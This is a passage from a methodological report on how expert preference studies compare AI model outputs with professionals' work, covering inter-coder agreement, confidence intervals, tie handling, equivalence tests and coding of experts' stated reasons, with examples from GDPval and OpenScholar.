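Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models only on items where people agree. This avoids penalising a model for a reasonable choice, but it could exclude a large part of professional work, where reasonable people often differ. Comparing the judge's answers with the full spread of human answers would keep those items but require more coders per pair.

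### High agreement without better work

The level of agreement alone doesn't prove that judgements are bad or that work is good. Liu and colleagues tested this with the topic labels described earlier. Three trained people and five models independently labelled 2,560 messages from teachers, using a list of 72 topics. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of labels two sources shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one source chose "grading" and "lesson planning" and the other chose "grading" and "homework", the overlap would be one third.

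The average overlap was 0.52 between two people's labels and 0.30 between a person's and a model's, so the models did worse by the usual standard. But when an education researcher compared the labels without knowing who had assigned them, the choices split almost evenly. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, the researcher preferred the person's labels 51.5% of the time (95% interval: 47.0% to 55.9%).

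The even split is an average across models that differed widely. The expert chose Claude Opus 4.8 over the human labels 58.8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 57.8%, but GPT-4o 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37.3%. A different selection of models would have changed the overall result. The differences also suggest that the expert wasn't guessing, because guessing would have produced an even split for every model.

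The people may have agreed with each other partly because they had trained together. They held three rounds of discussion before they began and wrote down how to handle borderline cases. For "entire lesson planning", their overlap was 0.50, but when only the models or only the people had used the label, the expert supported 56% of the models' uses and 32% of the people's. The people seem to have shared a narrow idea of what the label meant. For "tiered scaffolding", which means giving students different levels of support, the expert instead supported 86% of the people's uses and 27% of the models'.

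With only one expert, the study shows that agreement and an expert's preference can come apart, but not whose labels were better.

### When "both are plausible" is an excuse

A badly designed study can produce the same low kappa as a hard question. Researchers have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that both outputs are plausible, because it makes a weak result interesting. But if the instructions don't identify the intended reader, for example, coders will disagree about how technical an explanation should be. Calling this a difference of perspective leaves a fault in the instructions that one added sentence could have fixed.

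Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue for keeping disagreement that reflects people's real differences, but they don't assume that all disagreement does. They recommend running a small pilot and checking whether each disagreement came from a mistake or an ambiguity in the instructions. Suppose coders in a pilot agree on 55% of the pairs. The researchers then add to the instructions that the reader is a first-year student, and new coders agree on 80% of the same pairs. Much of the original disagreement came from leaving that detail out. If agreement stays at 55%, the cause is more likely to be something else, though it could still be carelessness rather than a real difference between the coders.

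Clearer instructions can also produce agreement that means little. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Similarly, coders in a preference study will agree if they are instructed to always choose the output with more citations, but their choices will no longer show which output an expert would rather use.

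Researchers who say that both outputs are plausible should show that their coders passed control pairs and that the disagreement persisted after they tried to clarify the instructions. They also need evidence for their preferred explanation. If the outputs are nearly tied, coders should report weak preferences and often change their minds. Coders who disagree because they weigh the criteria differently should make the same choices again a week later. If each coder made only one forced choice per pair and kappa is low, researchers can report that the coders disagreed, but they should leave the cause open.

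## What a preference rate shows

A preference rate of 60% estimates the chance that a certain kind of coder, comparing the model's output with a certain kind of reference on a certain kind of task, will choose the model's output. The rate can change with the kind of coder, reference or task, so it is not a general grade for the model.

OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about scientific literature, is a good example because its researchers compared three models with the same human answers. According to *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), the system searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer with citations, criticises the draft and revises it. One version used GPT-4o as the language model, and another used a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the purpose. The institute Ai2, which built the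 system with the University of Washington, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had published the work in February 2026.

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 108 questions and the reference answers, taking almost an hour for each. Sixteen experts, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with the models' answers, but no one judged answers to a question they had written. Between one and three experts judged each pair, and they could declare a tie. They preferred the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to the human answer 70% of the time, and the small version 51% of the time. When GPT-4o answered without searching the papers, they preferred its answer 32% of the time.

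### Changing one element at a time

One set of answers written by GPT-4o won 32% of comparisons, and another set won 70%. A preference rate therefore measures a model together with the tools and instructions used with it.

A preference rate depends just as much on the reference answers. The human answers here averaged 290 words and cited six papers. A professor with a week to work on them would probably have written better ones, which would have lowered all three rates. *GDPval* suggests that the output of strong models could one day replace the professionals' work as the reference. Every model's rate would then probably drop, even though no model had become worse.

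The choice of tasks can change a model's preference rate and even which model comes first. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate for every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one model's rate ranged from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law.

Different judges can also produce very different rates on the same pairs. When judging GPT-4o's prose, trained writers produced a rate of 19% and general readers 62%. The time judges spend probably matters too. OpenScholar's experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, while *GDPval*'s graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Five minutes is enough to read two short answers but not to look up the papers they cite, so OpenScholar's rates probably depend more on how convincing the citations looked than on whether they were right.

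### Sixty choices out of a hundred

Suppose coders choose the model's output in 60 of 100 pairs, with one judgement per pair and no ties. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 60%, from 50.4% to 69.6%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

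To test whether coders have any preference, researchers assume that the true rate is 50% and calculate the probability that chance would produce a result at least as far from 50% as theirs. For 60 out of 100, the exact probability is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but a common approximation gives 4.6%, just below it. Two papers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same result is significant. The interval is more useful than either conclusion because it shows that coders could prefer the model about as often as the reference, or more than twice as often.

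With 240 choices out of 400, the interval would be half as wide, from 55.2% to 64.8%.

Adding coders helps less than adding pairs. Suppose three coders judge each of the 100 pairs and choose the model 180 times out of 300. Coders who see the same pair tend to make the same choice, so the 300 judgements contain less information than 300 judgements of different pairs would. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of judgements by

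1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of coders per pair and r is the correlation between two coders' choices on the same pair. If r is 0.2, the divisor is 1.4, and the 300 judgements carry as much information as about 214 independent ones. The interval is then 53.4% to 66.6%, instead of 54.5% to 65.5%.

For a forced choice, r is the same as Kraemer's kappa, so the more the coders agree, the less each extra coder adds to the estimate of the rate. When three coders judge 100 pairs, their 300 judgements are worth 300 independent ones if kappa is 0, but only 100 if kappa is 1, because the second and third coders repeat the first one's choices. If kappa is 0.2, 100 pairs can't be worth more than 500 independent judgements, however many coders judge them.

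OpenScholar's experts agreed on 68% of comparisons when they could choose either side or a tie, and on 70% under a looser rule for ties. They would have agreed about 42% of the time if they had answered at random with the same overall shares of wins, ties and losses, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.45. A second expert's judgement on the same question therefore added only about 40% as much information as a judgement on a new question would have.

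The correction can be large for *GDPval*, where each model's rate comes from nine judgements on each of 220 tasks. If r were 0.2, the 1,980 judgements would be worth about 760 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, about 400. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 47.6% would grow from 2.2 points to 3.5 or 4.9 points, respectively. Using a single r is a simplification, because three of the nine judgements concern the same model output, while all nine involve the same professional's work.

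Researchers can also estimate an interval by resampling their own data, but the result depends on what they resample. For their agreement figures, Patwardhan and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and repeatedly drew new sets of grades from those that each output had received. Their intervals therefore allow for luck in the grading but not in the choice of tasks. To allow for both, they could have resampled whole tasks along with all their grades.

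### Would other experts choose the same way?

Researchers usually want to know about a whole profession, not just the people they hired. Suppose five lawyers each judge 1,000 different pairs and choose the model's output in 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75% of them. Together they choose it in 3,000 of 5,000 judgements, or 60%. Treating all 5,000 judgements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 58.6% to 61.4%.

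That interval is reasonable for these five lawyers. For lawyers in general, the interval runs from 46% to 74%, because the study sampled only five and their rates have a standard deviation of 11 points. Having the same lawyers judge another 1,000 pairs each would hardly narrow it, but adding 20 lawyers whose rates varied by the same amount would narrow it to about 55% to 65%.

The people who write the reference answers are also a sample. OpenScholar's 12 writers produced about nine answers each, so a single writer who kept answers unusually brief could have affected the results on about nine questions. With only 12 writers and 16 coders across three fields, the preference rates for scientists in general are less certain than they would seem from the 108 questions.

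### Counting ties

A model with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses can have four different preference rates.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Leave ties out | 40 / 90 | 44% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count a tie as a win | 50 / 100 | 50% |

Each rule is legitimate if the report states it, but a rate of 50% means the two sides are level only when ties are left out or count as half. If two equally good competitors tie 10% of the time, each has a rate of 45% when only wins count and 55% when ties count as wins. In the last row, coders preferred the reference in ten more pairs than they preferred the model, even though the rate is 50%.

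Asai and colleagues counted only wins. The shares of wins, ties and losses allow a comparison with the other rules.

| System | Win | Tie | Loss | Ties left out | Ties as half | Ties as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% | 57% | 63% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% | 73% | 77% |

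University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* reports that scientists preferred the small version's answers 51% of the time. They preferred the human answers only 37% of the time, not 49%, because the rest of the judgements were ties. The small version's lead is uncertain. With one judgement for each of the 108 questions, and ties counted as half, the interval for its preference rate would run from about 48% to 66%, which includes an even split. The extra judgements on some questions would narrow the interval a little, but allowing for differences between coders would widen it.

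Preference rates can also mislead when a paper counts ties in one rate but not in another. The GPT-4o version's answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten its answers to 50 questions. The shortened answers averaged 333 words, and experts preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. The full-length answers won or tied 77% of the time, so shortening seems to have made little difference, although the margin of error with 50 questions is about 12 points. The headline figure for the full-length answers is 70%, which excludes ties, so comparing it with the 75% would make shortening look helpful. The gap in length was also large in the *Nature* version, where the two systems' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words and the human answers 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

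OpenAI usually reports *GDPval* results as a combined rate of wins and ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard also gives a wins-only rate, which Epoch uses for its default chart. A reader could therefore find two quite different numbers for the same model, both described as its *GDPval* result.

Even the original paper is unclear about whether its win rate includes ties. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better, which excludes ties, and they give 39.0% for GPT-5. But CoinGeek, a news site, reported that GPT-5 won or tied in 38.8% of tasks. Wins alone can't exceed wins and ties together, so the 39.0% probably includes ties despite the definition.

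### Four meanings of 50%

If a model wins exactly half the time in a forced-choice study, at least four situations could have produced the result, and each would call for a different decision.

| Situation | Share of coders choosing the model | Kappa | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs are indistinguishable in quality | About half in every pair | Near 0 | Use the cheaper one |
| Each side is better on half the tasks | Nearly all in half the pairs, almost none in the rest | Near 1 | Use each where it is better |
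| Two camps of coders want opposite things | Half in every pair | Near 0 | Find out which camp the users belong to |
| The coders are guessing | About half in every pair | Near 0 | Find better coders |

The second situation is the easiest to detect. If a model writes better contract summaries than lawyers but worse court filings, researchers can see this by calculating a separate rate for each kind of task. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, the overall result was near even, but the rates for individual models ranged from 37% to 59%.

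These breakdowns need enough tasks in each group. *GDPval*'s human comparisons covered five tasks per occupation. Replacing a task on which graders unanimously preferred the professional's work with one on which they unanimously preferred the model's would raise the model's rate for that occupation by 20 points. A model that scores 30% in an occupation may therefore not be weak in it.

Guessing pulls every preference rate towards 50%, making a strong model look weaker and a weak model look stronger. If attentive coders would choose the model 80% of the time but 40% of the coders are guessing, the observed rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If a second study finds a rate closer to 50%, this may only mean that its coders paid less attention.

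### A non-significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose coders choose the model's output over a professional's in 52 of 100 pairs. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the model could be clearly worse or clearly better. The result isn't significantly different from 50%, but researchers can't conclude from this that the model performs as well as professionals. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, even if there were a real one.

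To show equivalence, researchers first choose a range of preference rates that are close enough to even for their purpose, such as 45% to 55%. They then test whether the true rate is above 45% and, separately, whether it is below 55%. They claim equivalence only if both results are statistically significant. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that range.

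| Model chosen | 95% interval | Different from 50%? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 42.2–61.8% | Not shown | 43.8–60.2% | Not shown |
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9–53.1% | Not shown | 47.4–52.6% | Yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.0–53.0% | Yes | 51.2–52.8% | Yes |

The results in the last row are consistent. The coders in that study have a real preference for the model, but it is smaller than the researchers had decided would matter.

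Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true preference rate is exactly 50%, a study needs about 860 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points. With three coders per pair and a correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same pair, it needs about 1,200 judgements on 400 pairs. Few expert studies are that large, and one that size would be very expensive if each judgement took an hour.

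Researchers must set the equivalence margin before they see the results. Otherwise, after seeing an interval of 42% to 62%, they could declare that ten or twelve points is close enough. The margin should also depend on how the outputs will be used. A five-point margin may be wide for product descriptions and far too wide for drug doses, where a preference rate is probably the wrong measure.

Someone deciding whether to replace a professional's work may only care that the model is not much worse, in which case the lower limit of the interval is enough. For OpenScholar's small version, with ties counted as half, the interval is 48% to 66%, which is entirely above 45%. If the researchers had chosen that threshold in advance, they could have claimed that its answers were at most slightly less popular than the human ones, but not that the two were equivalent, because the model's answers may be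 much more popular.

Even a successful equivalence test shows only that coders choose the two sides about equally often, not which of the four situations produced the even split. A model that is much better at half the tasks and much worse at the other half would pass.

### How much better, and whether it is good enough

A forced choice gives a barely noticeable advantage the same weight as a very large one. Suppose a model's tax advice is slightly clearer than an accountant's in 90 cases out of 100, but in the other 10 it tells the client to commit fraud. The model could have a preference rate of 90% even though nobody should use it.

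The rate also doesn't show whether either output is good enough. OpenScholar's experts gave each answer a separate usefulness score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as "useful". By that standard, 70% of GPT-4o's answers were useful, compared with 72% for OpenScholar's small version, although their preference rates were 19 points apart. GPT-4o lost most of its comparisons, mainly with answers that experts considered useful.

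These usefulness scores seem to have depended on the comparison too. Asai and colleagues report each model's score and its difference from the human score, which together give the human score in each comparison. Experts rated 84% of the human answers useful when they appeared beside GPT-4o's answers, 63% beside those from the small version of OpenScholar and 58% beside those from OpenScholar's GPT-4o version. All three comparisons drew on the same set of human answers. Different experts may have judged them in each comparison, but the most likely explanation is that a decent answer looks worse beside a more thorough one. Researchers who want to know whether an output is adequate should have some coders see it alone.

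The re-rating of GPT-5's losses in *GDPval*, described earlier, shows roughly how bad the losing outputs were. "Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. "Bad" meant unfit for use but not dangerous. "Acceptable but subpar" meant usable but weaker than the professional's work.

About 48% of the re-ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "acceptable but subpar", 26% were bad and 3% were catastrophic, while the other 23% favoured the model after all. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so these figures imply that about 2% of all its outputs were catastrophic and another 16% were bad. The true shares could be higher because nobody re-rated the outputs that had won or tied, and a grader can prefer an output without noticing a dangerous error in it.

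It would be wrong to raise GPT-5's score from 39% to 53% by adding the 23% of its losses that were overturned, because new experts would also have overturned some of its wins. Suppose a model has 40 wins and 60 losses, and new experts reverse 23% of each. It gains about 14 wins and loses about nine, so its rate rises to 45%. When new experts reverse the same share of wins and losses, the rate moves towards 50%, as it does when experts guess.

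Whether a loss means unusable work makes a large difference to estimates of how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks GPT-5 to do a task, reviews the result and does the task over again if it isn't good enough. On average, the task took a professional 404 minutes, the review took 109 and GPT-5 itself took about four. They assumed that the professional would redo the work whenever the model would have lost the comparison, which gives an average time of

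4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 359 minutes

The professional would work about 1.12 times as fast as without the model. But the later ratings classed only 29% of the losses as unfit for use. If the professional redid only those, the average time would be about 185 minutes, and they would work more than twice as fast as without the model. This estimate assumes that everything that won or tied was usable, and that the professional would accept work somewhat below their own standard. It also leaves out the consequences of any catastrophic error that the review missed, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their estimate.

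*GDPval* rates have risen quickly since then.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

All but the first come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026. OpenAI gave no *GDPval* result when it released GPT-6 Astra later that year, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

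Models had clearly overtaken the professionals on these tasks by April. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time and lost 15.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless more than two thirds of the judgements were ties. But the small differences near the top of the table mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 220 tasks. Comparing models with the same professionals will also become less informative as rates approach 100%, because a model that is slightly but reliably better than a professional will win nearly every time, as will one that is much better.

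GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate comes from tasks that include full instructions and leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, so it doesn't mean that the model can do 84.9% of a professional's job. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the remaining losses are. Losses fell from about 61% of comparisons for GPT-5 to about 15% for GPT-5.5, but only re-rating those that remain would show whether they are mostly matters of taste or mostly dangerous mistakes.

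*GDPval* rates also seem only loosely connected to what people do at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business use of its most advanced models grew faster in the kinds of department where the models' *GDPval* results had improved more. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

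## Coding the reasons experts give

Researchers need experts' reasons to learn what would have to change for experts to choose the model's output more often, because a preference rate doesn't show this. Experts usually give their reasons as free text. Researchers sort these using a codebook, which is a fixed list of rationale codes, and compare the codes with the experts' choices.

### From free text to codes

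Coders can write out their reasons, tick boxes or do both. Boxes are quick and give every coder the same options, but they can miss reasons that the researchers didn't think of and suggest reasons that the coder wouldn't have raised. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used both methods in *Can You Trust What You See?*, which asked 136 people without forensic training to tell real photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. After each judgement, participants ticked one to three of ten reasons, such as "Inconsistent lighting or shadows" or "Intuitive, hard to explain", and could add a comment, which they did 58% of the time. Roughly one comment in five drew on everyday experience, such as having seen the same damage when doing laundry, and the boxes only partly covered reasons of this kind.

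The codes can come from theory, from a sample of rationales, or from both. Tan and colleagues started with their ten boxes, then read a pilot sample of 200 reasons and added three codes: appeals to personal or professional knowledge, expressions of uncertainty, and reasons that said only that nothing looked wrong. A code like the last one is especially useful when language models write the rationales. When GPT-5.1 did the same task and called a photograph real, 96% of its reasons fell under this code, compared with 14% of people's.

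Each code needs an example and a rule for when to use it. For a code named "completeness", the rule might be "Use when the expert says that an output covers or leaves out something the task required", and the example might be "B never mentions the tax". The rule should also exclude near misses, such as when an expert calls an output "thorough" without saying what it covers.

One rationale can contain several reasons, so the rationale coder should be able to assign several codes. For each code, they should record which output the reason favours and whether it was decisive, and copy the words that justify the code so that someone else can check it. Experts often don't say which reason was decisive, and asking them is safer than having the rationale coder guess.

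Rationale coders shouldn't know which output came from the model, because knowing could change how they read a vague complaint. They also shouldn't correct the expert. If an expert wrongly says that an output contains an error, the coder should still record accuracy as a reason. A count of accuracy codes therefore measures what experts believed about the outputs, not how many errors the outputs contained.

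Finally, two people independently code the same sample of rationales, compare their codes and rewrite the rules that caused disagreement. They should test the revised rules on new rationales, since they have already discussed the first sample.

### Six rationales on three pairs

Suppose two history teachers, Anna and Ben, compare handouts for their pupils. Handout A is always the model's and handout B is a colleague's, though a real study would vary the order.

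| Topic | Coder | Choice | Rationale | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Anna | A | "A covers the alliances and the arms race. B has only the assassination." | Completeness, favours A (decisive) |
| | Ben | B | "A covers more, but it puts the assassination in 1915." | Completeness, favours A; accuracy, favours B (decisive) |
| Black Death | Anna | A | "A has much more detail on how the plague spread." | Detail, favours A (decisive) |
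| | Ben | B | "A has far too much detail for this class." | Detail, favours B (decisive) |
| Printing press | Anna | B | "B includes a source the pupils can discuss." | Examples, favours B (decisive) |
| | Ben | B | "B fits on one page." | Length, favours B (decisive) |

On the First World War, the teachers choose different answers for different reasons. Anna and Ben both think A covers more, but Anna doesn't mention its wrong date, which should be 1914. If she saw the error and thought it minor, she and Ben weigh accuracy differently, and both choices may be reasonable. If she missed it, she might switch to B once someone pointed it out. The codes can't show whether she saw the error, but the researchers now know to ask her.

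On the Black Death, both experts noticed that handout A is more detailed, but they gave this as the reason for opposite choices because they disagree about whether more detail is good. They may have different pupils in mind, in which case stating the class's age in the instructions could resolve the disagreement. If Ben had instead written that B was more detailed, one of them would have misjudged the texts, and the researchers could check which.

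A codebook that didn't record direction would give both teachers the code "detail" and make them appear to agree. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such cases for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, their study of how people choose between AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One reply recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend. Another also appeals to caring for the friend but recommends staying home, because a friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself.

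Anna and Ben both chose B on the printing press, for unrelated reasons. Percentage agreement and kappa count this as agreement, but it may not last. If the model's next handout fits on one page, Ben may switch to it while Anna stays with B.

Xu and colleagues report an example in which two biology experts compared two explanations of how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. The experts chose the same answer but disagreed about whether the two differed in content. One thought they gave nearly identical information and preferred the one with the clearer example. The other thought the losing answer lacked necessary detail.

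### What experts and crowdworkers mention

Xu and colleagues coded 50 of their experts' justifications and 50 written by crowdworkers for WebGPT, an OpenAI project that had trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. All 100 compared a model's answer with a human one. For each justification, they recorded which of nine qualities it mentioned and which were decisive: factual accuracy, completeness, ease of understanding, relevance, structure, grammar, use of examples, specificity and conciseness.

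Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was decisive for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Ease of understanding was decisive equally often in both groups, and more often than any other quality. Crowdworkers were more likely than experts to decide on conciseness or specificity, which people can judge without knowing the subject.

The comparison with crowdworkers is not a fair test of whether experts pay more attention to facts, though it makes sense that they would. The experts' form asked them to comment, where relevant, on factual errors, missing parts of the answer, irrelevant material, grammar and ease of reading. Experts had to justify their choices, while crowdworkers could choose whether to do so. Across all justifications, the average length was 174 words for experts and 46 for crowdworkers. At those lengths, about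 four expert justifications mentioned accuracy for every thousand words written, compared with about nine crowdworker justifications. This rate isn't a fair comparison either, because a justification counts once however long it is, but it shows how much the result depends on length.

The two groups also judged different questions and answers. The crowdworkers judged answers that came with source documents, and they mostly assessed accuracy by checking whether the documents supported the answer.

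The difference in completeness is uncertain even without these problems. Twelve out of 50 against six out of 50 is a gap of 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 27. The gap in mentions of accuracy is 32 points, with an interval from about 14 to 50, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Xu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that experts judge accuracy better, and they give a good example of an expert noticing that an answer wrongly said blood thinners break up clots. But people can mention accuracy often and still judge it badly, so someone would have to check the errors the experts reported to show that they judge it better.

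### One label per justification

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' justifications to find out why each model won or lost. Each justification received one label, or none if the reason was unclear. Besides the main reasons for losing described earlier, they report that Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it, ignored the supplied data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 and Grok had the fewest accuracy errors.

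Giving each loss a single label makes the results easy to read, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. But it discards every reason except one, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each lose 100 comparisons, and experts complain about accuracy in 40 of each model's losses. In 30 of the first model's 40, the experts also complain that it ignored the instructions, and "instructions" becomes the label. The labels then show 10 accuracy losses for the first model and 40 for the second, although experts criticized their accuracy equally often.

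A similar effect may have lowered Grok's count of accuracy errors, since Grok lost mainly by failing to follow instructions. An expert can't find errors in a file that was never delivered, and when a file has several faults, only the worst may be counted. Grok's low number of accuracy errors is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than GPT-5's, since GPT-5 had the fewest instruction failures.

Single labels also force a choice when two categories overlap. For example, a report in the wrong file format is both a formatting fault and a failure to follow instructions. Allowing both codes and marking one as decisive would keep the simple chart without losing the other code.

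### Is the reason there, and which way does it count?

The human readers in the Queneau study by Haverals and Martin only made choices, but the language models that served as judges also explained theirs. The researchers read several hundred of these explanations and built a codebook with six criteria. For each criterion, a coder recorded whether the explanation used it and whether the judgement of each text on that criterion was positive, negative or unclear. The coder also had to quote a supporting phrase.

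The rules focus on criteria that are easy to confuse. A rationale that only lists slang words gets the code for wording. To get the code for genre, a rationale must appeal to a standard, for example by calling something typical of the style. Saying that a text "captures the essence of the style" doesn't count as a comment on naturalness. When in doubt, coders were to leave a code out.

Two researchers independently coded 98 cases. Each case contained two rationales in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with the correct authorship labels and once with the labels swapped. They did not know which rationale the model had written with the correct labels.

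| Criterion | Agreed on whether it was present | Kappa for presence | Rationales where both found it | Kappa for direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules, such as metre | 86% | 0.71 | 65 | 0.94 |
| Wording and sounds | 96% | 0.71 | 177 | 0.88 |
| Naturalness | 71% | 0.34 | 26 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 87% | 0.70 | 56 | 0.88 |
| Novelty | 74% | 0.27 | 19 | 0.96 |
| Fit with the genre | 75% | 0.49 | 91 | 0.95 |

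When both researchers found a criterion in a rationale, they nearly always agreed on which text it favoured. They agreed less often on whether a criterion was present. The kappa for novelty is low partly because the code is rare, as Haverals and Martin point out, but also because the researchers disagreed about when it applied. At least one researcher found novelty in about 70 of the 196 rationales, and both found it in only 19. A count of novelty codes would therefore depend heavily on who did the coding.

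The high agreement on direction also needs careful interpretation because it excludes every rationale where only one researcher found the criterion, and these were probably the vaguer ones. Direction may also be easy to code because rationales are usually positive about the chosen text. Language models wrote all these rationales, so the same codebook might work better or worse on experts' notes.

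### Language models as rationale coders

Haverals and Martin estimate that coding their 5,846 cases by hand would have taken hundreds of hours, so they gave the codebook to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a criterion as present if at least two of the three models found it. Tan and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 to code all 7,173 reasons in their study, and warn that it may share blind spots with the models whose reasons it coded.

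When several models code the same rationales, their agreement doesn't show that the codes are right. Suppose 20 rationales out of 100 discuss naturalness, and another 30 only list dialect words. If three models all give the naturalness code to these 50 and to no others, they agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, although 30 of the 50 codes are wrong. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may well misapply a rule in the same way.

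Something similar may have happened with naturalness in the Queneau study. The models agreed with one another more than the two researchers did (average kappa 0.48 versus 0.34). But both researchers had found naturalness in only 38% of the rationales where the models found it (precision). The models found it in 93% of the rationales where both researchers had (recall). For wording, precision was 98% and recall 97%.

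The 38% doesn't prove the models were wrong the rest of the time. The figures imply that the models found naturalness in about 64 of the 196 rationales, and that both researchers found it in 26. In roughly 57 others, only one researcher found it, so the models may often have matched one of them. Still, the models' count would be about two and a half times the researchers' joint count, which the models' higher kappa doesn't show.

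Tan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models make the same mistakes, from a task that involved spotting AI-generated photographs rather than coding reasons. They tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the correctness of any two models' answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. All four missed 39% of the AI-generated images, whereas independent models with the same average accuracy would all have missed about 10%. Some images are harder for everyone, which would produce some of this overlap. The correlation between people and individual models was only 0.26 to 0.34, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But the study had fewer than three human judgements per image on average, and that noise would also have lowered the correlation.

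The better test is to compare the models with people, separately for each code. Park and colleagues used another check that would suit models that code rationales. GPT-5.5 wrote replies, each meant to recommend a particular option for a particular reason. In 408 judgements of 80 replies, 42 people who hadn't seen the intended answers then identified the recommendation and the reason. To pass, they had to get both right at least 85% of the time. The researchers also checked that accuracy differed by no more than five percentage points between people who shared the value in a reply and people who didn't. Researchers could write rationales with known codes in the same way and see whether a model identifies the codes. Such rationales would probably be clearer than real ones, so passing the test would be a minimum requirement.

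### Linking reasons to choices

Counting how often experts mention a reason is a poor way to find out what matters to them. The experts in the Reddit study mentioned accuracy most often, but ease of understanding was more often decisive. Counts also depend on the task. In the study by Haverals and Martin, formal rules came up in 25% of all cases, but in 100% of those about writing without the letter "e" and 3% of those about Cockney. Counts also vary with who gives the reasons. Clarity came up in 66% of GPT-4o Mini's cases and 7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, although both models judged the same texts.

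A cross-table of codes against choices is more informative. Suppose coders make 100 forced choices and cite accuracy in 60 rationales and clarity in 30. They cite both in 24 and neither in 34.

| Reasons cited | Rationales | Chose the more accurate output | Chose the clearer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36 | 23 | – |
| Clarity only | 6 | – | 5 |
| Both, favouring the same output | 12 | 12 | 12 |
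| Both, favouring different outputs | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 66 | 36 of 60 | 28 of 30 |

Coders cited accuracy twice as often as clarity, but they chose the output they called more accurate 60% of the time and the one they called clearer 93% of the time. The fourth row is the most useful because it shows the cases where the two reasons conflict. In those cases, the coders chose the output they called clearer 11 times out of 12.

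With more codes, the table soon becomes too large to read, and a logistic regression can estimate the contribution of each reason while holding the others constant. Let A be 1 if the rationale says that the model's output is more accurate, −1 if it says that the reference is, and 0 if it doesn't mention accuracy. Let C do the same for clarity, and let p be the probability that the coder chooses the model's output. If the coders have no general leaning towards either side, fitting the regression to the table gives roughly

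log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.6A + 2.8C

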